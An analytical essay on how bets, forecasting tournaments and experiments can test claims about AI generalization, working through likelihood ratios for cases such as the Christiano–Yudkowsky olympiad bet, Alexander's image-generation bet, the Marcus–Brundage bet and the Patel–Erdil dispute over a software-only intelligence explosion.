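In Cacioli's study, models whose training text included more noun labels did slightly better at two of the three sizes, with p-values of 0.04 to 0.05. Many researchers would have reported that as a finding, but Cacioli had registered a limit of 0.025 and called the trend only suggestive. A different threshold was badly chosen. It required accuracy on new sentence patterns to be at least 75% of accuracy on the usual ones. The models met it by guessing on both, and Cacioli describes this hypothesis as "vacuously confirmed".

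Registration still left Cacioli some choices. After seeing the results, Cacioli added a test of whether the scores were close enough to 50% to count as chance. The data showed that they were within 10 percentage points of 50%, but couldn't show that they were within 5. Cacioli also replaced the registered statistical model with another that led to the same conclusions, and didn't carry out 5 of the 155 planned runs. The paper discloses all of these changes, and the main hypothesis fails regardless of them.

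A more serious problem is that the test may have been impossible. If a prompt contains only a new noun, nothing in it indicates which shape goes with that noun, so even a perfect learner would have to guess. A fair question would first give one example of the noun, and the paper's description of these questions doesn't mention one. Cacioli confirmed that an ideal statistical learner could find the shape rule in the training text, but that doesn't show that it could pass the test. Cacioli worked alone, so only one side of the disagreement committed to a prediction in advance. A reviewer who saw the plan beforehand, as at the NeurIPS workshops, might have noticed the problem, as might someone who expected the models to succeed and had to give a numerical prediction.

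### The olympiad bet

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagree about how abruptly AI will improve. In November 2021 they looked for a prediction that would separate their views. They settled on whether an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, in any year from 2022 to 2025 (Christiano, 2022, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*). Christiano put the probability at 8% and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. Systems from OpenAI and Google reached that standard in July 2025, and Christiano accepted that he had lost.

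Taking Yudkowsky's figure as exactly 16%, the likelihood ratios are:

gold: 0.16 / 0.08 = 2 in Yudkowsky's favour

no gold: 0.92 / 0.84 ≈ 1.1 in Christiano's favour

So the result should shift the odds between them by only a factor of two, which Christiano called one bit of "epistemic credit". Before the result, an undecided observer should have expected about 0.011 bits of information from this bet, a twenty-fifth of what they should expect from the 80/20 test. Someone who gave Yudkowsky's outlook a 5% chance of being the better guide would need to see five independent wins like this one before favouring it.

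Even a ratio of two to one may be too high. One commenter thought a ratio nearer 1.05 was reasonable because neither man had studied the question closely, and Christiano largely agreed. In a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, he recalled he had at first thought a gold by 2025 was out of reach, but raised his estimate within the week after looking at old problems and medal cutoffs. So his 8% was partly a judgement about how hard the olympiad is, and would have been right or wrong for reasons unrelated to AI.

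The wording also caused trouble. Yudkowsky had spoken of the ability existing "by end of 2025", while Christiano meant an AI built before that summer's contest. Christiano said he would have given a probability of 10% if an AI could attempt the 2025 problems until December. He also had to add rules about time limits, partial credit and companies that might run a hundred attempts and report the best. The July results made the difference between the deadlines irrelevant.

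The bet was mainly about speed. Christiano wrote beforehand that it didn't bear much on "deep facts about intelligence", since he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems. A specialized theorem prover would have counted as much as a general chatbot. Christiano thought a prover might well win gold if that year's problems suited it, but that a language model was very unlikely to solve hard problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

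The result was mixed. The winning systems were language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary English, which is more interesting for generalization than the medal. But they solved only five of the six problems, missing a combinatorics problem that was the hardest under a definition Christiano had fixed in advance. He had given AI a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem in any of those years, but Yudkowsky never gave a number for it, so their forecasts on that question can't be compared. By then, one reader of the original post had lost track of the underlying disagreement.

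### Alexander's five pictures

The blogger Scott Alexander made a bet that was closer to a dispute about generalization. In June 2022, the image generator DALL-E 2 could draw a fox, an astronaut and lipstick, but put the lipstick on the astronaut when asked to put it on the fox. Alexander expected slightly better language models to fix this. A commenter called Vitor thought the fix would require an internal model of the world, and that truly solving the problem might be as hard as building a fully general AI.

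*Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (Alexander, 2025) describes a bet based on five prompts, such as "a 3D render of an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick". On 1 June 2025, the best available model would draw ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win $100 if at least one picture was right in every detail for three of the five prompts. The writer Gwern would settle disagreements.

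After three months, Alexander announced that he had won the bet, based on pictures from Google's Imagen. Readers objected, and evaluators at Surge, a company that grades AI output, gave Imagen credit for only one of the five prompts. One problem was that the basketball was more orange than red. In January 2024 they gave DALL-E 3 credit for two, which angered people who had bet on a win in prediction markets. In June 2025, ChatGPT's 4o model got all five right on the first try, and Gwern ruled for Alexander.

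The scoring rule was generous. If attempts are independent, a model that draws each picture correctly one time in ten has a 65% chance of at least one good picture in ten tries, and about a 77% chance of winning the bet. Alexander came to think the judges had been right to reject the earlier models, which seemed to get some details right by coincidence. The 4o model succeeded on its first try, which is much stronger evidence than the terms required.

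In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus agrees that Alexander won but denies that 4o has mastered compositionality, the ability to build a whole from its parts as instructed. The prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them or on similar pictures. Marcus asked 4o for a stage with a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear and two other odd characters, and it failed four times in a row. Alexander had also reported that 4o failed on a long prompt he wrote.

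But leaks don't seem to explain all of the improvement. Marcus tried a new prompt, a scientist in a nightclub balancing a red basketball on a blue frisbee, and 4o drew it correctly. He thought the model was much better than DALL-E 2. So both men could accept that it handled some new combinations and failed on more complicated ones. Vitor's claim was about a general ability, and five known prompts couldn't show its limits.

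Alexander and Vitor could have made their bet more informative by agreeing on lists of ten characters, ten places, ten animals and ten objects, then drawing the prompts by lot on the last day. The lists would allow 10,000 combinations, too many for a developer to prepare for one at a time. They could also have predicted how many details a prompt could contain before the model failed, then added details until it did. Marcus offered Alexander another bet, that counterexamples will still be easy to find at the end of 2027. They would need to define "easy", for example by fixing the number of prompts a tester may try within an hour.

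### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Marcus already had a bet on that date with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they list ten tasks. Ordinary adults can do some of them, such as following the plot of a new film and mastering the basics of a new video game within hours. Others require an expert or an exceptional person, such as writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code, writing a Pulitzer-quality book, writing an Oscar-quality screenplay and making a Nobel-level discovery.

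If AI can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. On average, these odds favor Brundage only if the chance of success is above 20/22, or about 91%, and favor Marcus at any chance below that. Marcus could therefore accept them whether he thinks success is nearly impossible or quite likely, and an added note says readers should not infer his beliefs from the odds.

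The bet between Brundage and Marcus is hard to use as evidence without knowing the probability each assigned to success. If Brundage's figure is 92% and Marcus's is 10%, success would favour Brundage by about 9 to 1. If Marcus's is 80%, it would favour Brundage by only 1.15 to 1. Bettors who want others to learn from the result should publish their probabilities as well as the stakes.

The terms have also changed since the bet began. An amendment specifies that biographies and obituaries must match those in the New York Times in length and quality. The original mathematics task was to convert arbitrary published proofs into a form a computer can check. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, the task became converting 20 papers out of 20, using only theorems already in formal libraries or close to them. An agreed panel of judges has broad discretion over everything else.

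*2025 in AI predictions* quotes Marcus's forecast that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. In September 2026, he put the number solved at "approximately zero" (Marcus, 2026, *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*). That is one bettor's count, and he made it before two developments that the judges may have to consider. GPT-6 Astra has since done almost perfectly on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games, and AI was used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which might count as a Nobel-level discovery. Brundage will still find it hard to win, because he loses if AI fails more than two tasks, and it could easily fail the book and the screenplay.

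Both men agreed that eight out of ten would be strong evidence of general intelligence. The video game task tests generalization fairly directly, since the game must be new. But the rules allow some tailoring, with a suggested budget of about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. If a system passed after that much preparation, it might show only that developers can apply their methods to a new task, not that skill carries over by itself.

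### How the 2022 forecasters did

Bets usually involve two people and one event, so luck matters a lot. Tournaments reduce this problem by including many questions. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 participants answered questions on AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics. The specialists and superforecasters failed to persuade one another about threats to humanity, but the tournament also included questions with nearer deadlines. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examines 38 of these that had been settled by mid-2025. Overall, the specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate.

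AI was an exception, with both groups underestimating its progress, superforecasters more so, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Language models did better than expected on competition mathematics (MATH), multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and a reading test with long passages (QuALITY). The Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI risk, reports that superforecasters gave the AI outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, while specialists gave them 24.6%.

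That is a ratio of about 2.5 in the specialists' favour. Multiplying such ratios across questions would wrongly treat each question as a separate test. If AI as a whole improves faster than someone expects, that person will be wrong about mathematics, reading and general knowledge together.

These questions also provide little evidence about generalization, because a sceptic who expected rapid progress through memorization would have forecast the answers as accurately as an optimist.

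### A Millennium Prize problem

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel called LEAP, which has more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, according to *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. In August and September 2025, the institute asked the panel whether AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem. There are seven of these mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize, and people had solved only one in 25 years.

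LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public how likely AI was to solve, or substantially assist in solving, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. The median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, and the other groups gave similar figures. These forecasts were much too low, as AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026 and the Riemann hypothesis that November.

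The groups gave similar medians, so this result doesn't favour experts over the public. But a quarter of the experts gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, while another quarter gave 10% or less, and the outcome favours the first quarter over the second by at least 5 to 1.

The panel also asked people for their reasons, which makes this question more relevant to generalization than any of the benchmarks. Forecasters who gave low probabilities often said these problems need "deep conceptual breakthroughs" or an entirely new kind of AI. One specialist wrote that current AI could get new results with known techniques, but only ones that top mathematicians would find very easy. Those who gave high probabilities mostly expected improved versions of existing models to be enough. The claim that language models could get only easy new results was definite, and it was wrong. Those who said a breakthrough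 was necessary can still argue about whether the proofs contain one.

Other reasons for low forecasts had nothing to do with what AI can do. Some forecasters thought 2027 was almost impossible, however good the mathematics, because the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication. Others disagreed about how much help counts as "substantial". A forecaster could therefore give a low number because they think AI can't produce new ideas or because they think prize committees are slow. If the institute published each person's main reason next to their forecast, readers could tell these cases apart.

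### Eighteen months of forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared many forecasts, including his own, with what had happened by October 2026.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
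| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they predicted would happen in six months took six to 18 months. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or the size of the economy by this point.

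The errors on the technical measures nearly all run in the same direction, but they aren't independent. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the faster and slower trends. Someone who expected the faster trend to continue would have done well on most of the list without any view about how models generalize.

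Individual successes can also mislead. Todd mentions that Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the progress in mathematics, which Marcus had dismissed as "pure fantasy". But *2025 in AI predictions* also records Aidan McLau's forecast of a 60% chance that OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, and none did. With enough bold forecasters, someone will be right about almost anything, so judging whether bold forecasts tend to be right requires a complete record, such as one from a tournament.

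### Separating generalization from speed

A forecast with a deadline mixes two questions. Suppose the event is that AI masters some unfamiliar kind of task by 2028, and that this requires mastering the familiar version first. Then:

P(unfamiliar by 2028) = P(familiar by 2028) × P(skill carries over in time, if familiar by 2028)

Two people can disagree completely about generalization and still give the same answer:

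| | Familiar version by 2028 | Skill carries over | Unfamiliar version by 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic who expects fast progress | 90% | 30% | 27% |
| Optimist who expects slow progress | 30% | 90% | 27% |

The optimist and the sceptic gave the same probability that a model would succeed at the unfamiliar task by 2028, so the result can't favour either of them. If they had instead forecast how the first model to master the familiar version would do on the unfamiliar one, a success would favour the optimist by 3 to 1 and a failure would favour the sceptic by 7 to 1. They should therefore tie the forecast to a score on the familiar task rather than a date.

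It also helps to restrict how the AI can be prepared for the test. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores a forecast that by the end of the year AI would match a typical ten-year-old at Pokémon or another game of similar difficulty. The forecast still has a deadline, but its terms ruled out special fine-tuning and allowed only a general-purpose harness, so a company couldn't satisfy it by training a model on that one game. The author also paired each forecast given about an 80% chance with a harder one given about 20%, so readers can see roughly where the author expected AI to stop.

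Todd's own missed forecast shows why the two questions need separate answers. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by December 2027, and he gives two reasons for being so far off. He underestimated how quickly models would master FrontierMath, a mistake about speed. He also overestimated the gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need new insight, a mistake about generalization. If he had recorded the chance of a Millennium proof within a year of a model scoring 90% on FrontierMath, we could tell how much each mistake contributed.

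## How far a result should move a forecast

A test result changes how strongly someone believes a claim about generalization, and that change in belief then changes their forecast. The forecast usually moves much less than the belief does.

### The two steps

Call the claim C and the forecast event F. For example, C might be that skill gained on checkable problems carries over to uncheckable work, and F might be that AI can do any remote job by 2035. Then:

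P(F) = P(F | C) × P(C) + P(F | not C) × [1 − P(C)]

Suppose F has a 60% chance if the claim is true and a 30% chance if it is false. Someone undecided about the claim should forecast 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 45%. If the model then passes the 80/20 test that had a 30% chance of giving a coin-toss result, their belief in the claim should rise from 50% to 71%, and their forecast to 0.6 × 0.71 + 0.3 × 0.29, or about 51%. If the model fails, their forecast should fall to about 39%. Even if they became certain that the claim was true or false, their forecast would stay between 30% and 60%.

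There is a shorter way to get the same answer:

change in forecast = change in belief × [P(F | C) − P(F | not C)]

Here that is 21 points × 0.3, or about 6 points. The part in brackets measures how much the claim matters to the forecast, and experts can estimate it before anyone runs an experiment. If an expert's two figures are 50% and 45%, no test of the claim can move their forecast by more than 5 points, so the claim isn't a crux for them.

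The calculation assumes that the result affects the forecast only by changing the probability of the claim, and that the two conditional probabilities stay the same. A very surprising result can change those too, which seems to be what happened to Patel.

### Results that share a cause

VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that in ten days of November 2026, AI systems helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, separate major classes of algebraic problems by difficulty and solve a series of conjectures in combinatorics. These results all happened because the leading models have become very good at mathematics, so they aren't separate pieces of evidence that AI generalizes.

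Suppose models had a 95% chance of becoming this good at mathematics if their skill carries over to uncheckable work, and an 80% chance if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is about 1.19. Treating ten theorems as ten independent results would raise this to the tenth power, about 5.6, and move someone from 50% to 85% confidence that the skill carries over. If the theorems all follow from the same mathematical skill, the ten together have a ratio of at most 1.19, which would move that person only to 54%, and further theorems would not raise it.

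VentureBeat also mentions a candidate framework for a quantum theory of gravity. A computer can't check whether a theory of gravity describes the real world, so if physicists accept this one, that would be better evidence of transfer than another proof.

Agreement between AI reviewers raises the same problem. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, describes how a working mathematician gives a promising argument to two or three other models and asks what is wrong with it. Idrissi doesn't treat their agreement as a vote, because the models' errors are not independent. Suppose a model approves 90% of sound proofs and 30% of flawed ones. One approval favours soundness by 3 to 1, and three independent approvals would favour it by 27 to 1. But if a fifth of flawed proofs contain an error that every model misses, three approvals favour it by only about 3.6 to 1.

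### Failures that may come from the set-up

As with a possibly unusable prompt, doubt about the set-up weakens the evidence from a failure but not the evidence from a success.

Erdil and Barnett discussed a puzzle by Colin Fraser, who studies the limits of language models, in *Disagreements on AGI timelines* (2025). A model gets a folder of numbered files (16, as Erdil recalled), one of which contains a password. The instructions say that if a file is empty, so are all the files with lower numbers. Each command costs a dollar. The password has to be in the last file, because if that file were empty, all the others would be too. Reasoning models missed this and opened files at random until they found the password.

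A model that can't make the inference will still open the last file first about one time in 16. If a model that can make the inference opens that file first 80% of the time, a failure is about 4.7 times as likely from a model that can't as from one that can. If there is also a 40% chance that the unusual command-line set-up makes every model fail, that ratio falls to about 1.9. A success is still about 13 times as likely from a model that can make the inference as from one that can't.

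Erdil thought the models might solve the problem if someone presented it as a puzzle in the right way. That makes the failure weaker evidence that they can't reason, but it is little reason to discount the failure in a forecast about ordinary jobs, where nobody will rewrite every problem as a puzzle first. Barnett had a similar experience with Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser. It kept going back to the same content, although he thought a chatbot could have told him how to reach the next page. Before deciding how much to attribute a failure to the set-up, experts should ask whether the forecast is about what a model can do with expert help or what it does without it.

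### How long a failure lasts

When models fail a test, the result applies only to the models tested. Patel describes how quickly some well-known failures in mathematics went out of date. In 2023 people complained that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2024 that they could barely solve any problems from a high-school competition. Models won olympiad gold in 2025, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The earlier complaints were accurate, but a forecast that assumed they would still hold two years later would have been badly wrong.

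Some failures probably last longer than others. Erdil argued in 2025 that abilities in which people differ widely should be easier for AI to match than abilities nearly everyone has. In chess, machines needed roughly a 100,000-fold combined improvement in computing and software to go from the level of an ordinary club player to that of a world champion. A range that wide suggests evolution never optimized people for chess, so the human standard isn't very demanding. Most people can assemble flat-pack furniture, which suggests evolution did optimize us for handling objects. This argument is a version of Moravec's paradox, the observation that things people find easy are often hard for machines. Erdil offered it only as a tendency and said there were counterexamples.

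A model's failure on a test becomes weaker evidence about future models as the forecast extends further ahead. Suppose a new generation of models arrives every six months, and each has a 40% chance of passing a test that all earlier models failed. The chance that no model has passed after two years is then 13% (0.6⁴). If each generation has only a 10% chance of passing, it is 66%. A failure from December 2026 could therefore be useful for a forecast about 2027 and nearly useless for one about 2035. For the longer forecast, a trend across several generations is better evidence. Erdil said that clear, rapid improvement on a trustworthy test of agency, the ability to carry out and adapt plans, would convince him.

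### Expected updates must balance

Nobody can coherently expect a test to move their belief in a particular direction, because the possible beliefs afterwards, weighted by their chances, must average out to the present one:

P(C) = P(pass) × P(C | pass) + P(fail) × P(C | fail)

A pass can raise a forecast only if a fail would lower it. Suppose an optimist gives a claim a 50% chance of being true, thinks a pass is 90% likely, and says a pass would raise their forecast to 52%. A fail must then lower it to 32%, because 0.9 × 52 + 0.1 × 32 = 50. If the optimist says a fail would only mean the test came too early, and would leave them at 50%, then a pass can't raise their forecast either.

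Tao (2026) complains that AI companies refuse to disclose their negative results, and that this is partly why nobody can draw a clear line between problems AI can solve and problems it can't. Someone who raises their forecast after each announced proof should lower it a little after each month without one. Few people make the second adjustment, since the lack of an announcement doesn't get reported.

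Barnett used the same principle against Erdil. He argued that if every change Erdil had made to his forecast over three years had brought the date closer, Erdil could predict the next change and should "update all the way" now. Erdil answered that he hadn't changed his forecast often enough to show a bias. His estimate for AI that could do any remote job had fallen from 40 years away in 2023 to about 30 in 2025. In another 2025 interview, he told Patel that a complete replacement for remote workers would arrive around 2045, or 20 years away. His two answers in 2025 differed by as much as his revision since 2023, so it is hard to see a pattern in his forecasts.

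A forecast can reasonably move in the same direction several times in a row. If good news has a 90% chance each time and bad news would cause a much larger change, five pieces of good news in a row will happen 59% of the time. But the forecaster should be able to say what the bad news would be and how far it would move the forecast back.

### What changed Patel's mind

In December 2025, Patel doubted a popular argument that AI would progress fast because companies could train models narrowly to do AI research, then have a million automated researchers work out how to build a system that learns as people do. He found it "super implausible" that researchers without the learning abilities of children would solve a problem that had defeated people for most of a century. By November 2026, he thought AI might match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, or even a couple of months.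 He expected it to match the best experts in every field by 2030, and thought this plausible as early as 2027.

He still thinks models are worse than humans at almost everything, but he seems to have raised his estimate of how far AI can get without learning the way people do. In the formula, if C is the claim that models can learn unfamiliar work as readily as people, his P(C) hardly moved but his P(F | not C) rose sharply.

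Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose he gave C a 10% chance, and gave superintelligence by 2030 an 80% chance if C was true and a 5% chance if it was false. His forecast would have been 12.5%. If he raises the 5% to 55% and changes nothing else, his forecast rises to 57.5%. With the original 5%, an experiment on C would have had to raise his belief in C from 10% to 70% to move the forecast that far.

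Mathematics is fairly good evidence for this kind of change. Patel needed to know whether a system without human-like learning could do first-rate research on well-defined problems. One Millennium proof largely answers that, so it doesn't matter that later proofs have the same cause. He also needs AI research to resemble mathematics, and argues that AI is even better suited to AI research. Working through a list of conjectures has limited value to mathematicians, who mostly want theorems for the understanding they bring, but AI companies want whatever makes training work better, whether or not anyone understands it.

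He also cites more direct evidence. METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that progress on well-defined tasks there was twice as fast as a year earlier, and that most of the acceleration was probably due to the company's use of AI. Anthropic reported that Claude led over 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. METR's finding is stronger because it comes from outsiders and concerns results rather than usage. However, *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff* (a January 2026 post) notes a difficulty in separating causes, since faster progress at a company could come from more computing power for experiments as well as from more labour.

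### What Erdil doubts

Erdil mainly doubts what he calls a software-only singularity, in which AIs make AI research so much more efficient that progress explodes even though computing power and real-world data stay roughly fixed. He told Patel that this had a 10–20% chance of happening within three years, and that the evidence didn't justify a higher estimate. Kokotajlo put it at over 50%. In odds, 20% is 1 to 4 and 50% is 1 to 1, so a result with a likelihood ratio of 4 would raise the top of Erdil's range from 20% to 50% if it bore directly on the forecast. A result about generalization bears on the forecast only indirectly, through the second step.

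Progress in mathematics did not change Erdil's forecast much in 2025 either. He observed that models had gone from worse than almost any human programmer to among the best at competitions, but had improved much more slowly at planning and adapting. Claude had needed about 72 hours to get out of an early cave in a Pokémon game, although it had seen many walkthroughs. He also thought automating mathematics would add little to the economy, because mathematics is only one of perhaps hundreds of inputs.

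Patel and Erdil disagree, roughly, about whether improvements that AI researchers find by working on checkable measures, with about the same computing power and data, will also make models competent at unfamiliar work. Patel thinks they will, because learning algorithms are general. The transformer, the design behind current language models, was invented for translation and turned out to work for other text and for images. Erdil's remarks in 2025 suggest that he would expect much of the gain to be limited to the subjects that were measured.

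### An experiment on that claim

A company could give a team of AI agents a fixed amount of computing and data and ask them to improve its method of training models. The agents would see only checkable scores, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't trained on. Outsiders would prepare several unpublished video games and simulated office jobs and keep them hidden from the agents. The company would train one model with the old method and one with the new, using the same amount of computing for each. The new method would pass if its model closed at least half the gap on these tasks between the old model and people given the same practice time.

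Patel would have to expect a pass, because he says general progress should show up in how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen. Someone with Erdil's 2025 view should expect better text prediction and mathematics but only small gains on the games and jobs. If Erdil now expects a pass too, their disagreement doesn't depend on transfer, and they should test something else.

The table shows how the result might change a forecast that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029. It uses the test with a 30% chance of a coin-toss result and a likelihood ratio of about 2.4. All the numbers are invented except Erdil's current forecast of 20%.

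| | Someone with Patel's outlook | Someone with Erdil's outlook |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the claim about transfer | 80% | 30% |
| Chance of the event if the claim is true | 65% | 50% |
| Chance of the event if it is false | 15% | 7% |
| Forecast now | 55% | 20% |
| Forecast after a pass | 60% | 29% |
| Forecast after a fail | 46% | 13% |

Their forecasts differ by 35 points before the experiment, about 31 after a pass and 33 after a fail. If both became certain that the claim was true, they would still differ by 15 points, because they disagree about how much computing the next step would need.

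Epoch AI's Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill propose experiments on that question in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They define the returns to research, r, so that doubling research effort multiplies the efficiency of AI software by 2^r. If r is above 1, better AI speeds up research enough to keep progress accelerating, and if r is below 1, the acceleration fades. Their estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, are very uncertain, and assume that extra AI researchers can make up for scarce computing. Allowing for a moderate computing bottleneck cuts the estimates to a third and puts all the central ones below 1. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines the same bottleneck, whose effect depends on whether thinking can replace experiments or mostly requires more of them.

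Ho and Whitfill suggest randomly giving researchers different computing budgets and measuring how much each group discovers. If the groups with small budgets discovered nearly as much as the others, Erdil should raise his forecast. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that methods that work in small training runs may fail in the largest ones, and that few organizations could afford to check.

They also say that a software explosion would look less likely if most past progress came from better data. Patel has since helped run a study of this kind, which compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that data explained more of the improvement. He doesn't think the result counts against his forecast, because the better data came mainly from improved filtering and from synthetic text, which AI researchers can produce without expertise in other fields. Both readings of the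 result are reasonable, so the two sides needed to agree beforehand that data gathered from the real world would count against an explosion but data improved by clever filtering would not.

### When moving the threshold is fair

Both men have changed what they think AI must do before it transforms the economy. In 1970, the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos proposed a test for such changes. He accepted Duhem's point that scientists can protect a theory from a bad result by revising an auxiliary assumption, and thought they were often right to do so. Under his test, a revision is legitimate if the revised theory predicts something the old one didn't, and it succeeds if some of those predictions come true. Lakatos called a series of such revisions progressive. He called a series degenerating if each revision only accommodates results already known.

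His test fits a case in astronomy. When Uranus strayed from its calculated path, astronomers kept Newton's theory and proposed an unseen planet. They worked out where it should be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune within about a degree of that position. Astronomers made the same kind of revision for Mercury, proposing a planet called Vulcan. They also predicted where to look for it, but observers never confirmed it. A revision can therefore be legitimate and still be wrong, like ARC Prize's prediction that AI would go on needing more actions than people.

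Patel defended moving the goalposts in December 2025. If someone had shown him Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of all knowledge work. It couldn't, so he concluded that there was more to intelligence and work than he had realized. Stopping there would have been evasion, but he also identified continual learning (the ability to keep learning from experience, as people do at work) as what was missing. He predicted that by 2030 models would make significant progress on it and earn hundreds of billions of dollars without automating all knowledge work. He also predicted that he would then say AGI still needed "X, Y, and Z". That last prediction fails Lakatos's test because anyone can decide what X, Y, and Z are after seeing the results.

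Erdil made a similar revision in 2025. He noted that common-sense questions about moving objects around were once a popular example of what models couldn't handle, and that models had become increasingly good at them without transforming the economy. He concluded that intelligence has components that people don't notice until AI gets stuck on them. He then predicted that AI would master another ability as important as mathematics before 2030, and that it probably wouldn't be agency. The revision passes because that prediction could turn out to be wrong.

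His next test may be harder to judge. In 2025 he said that competence at Pokémon games without known walkthroughs would change his views more than the growth in AI companies' revenue had. He now expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam, and his median for full automation is still 2040. If he is confident about the games, the 2040 date should already reflect that, so a success should move it only slightly earlier and a failure should move it later by more. But players have published walkthroughs for many games on Steam, and a win on those wouldn't meet the condition he set in 2025. This objection would be valid whenever he raised it, but in 2026 it would refine the test, whereas after an AI had beaten the games it would look like evasion.
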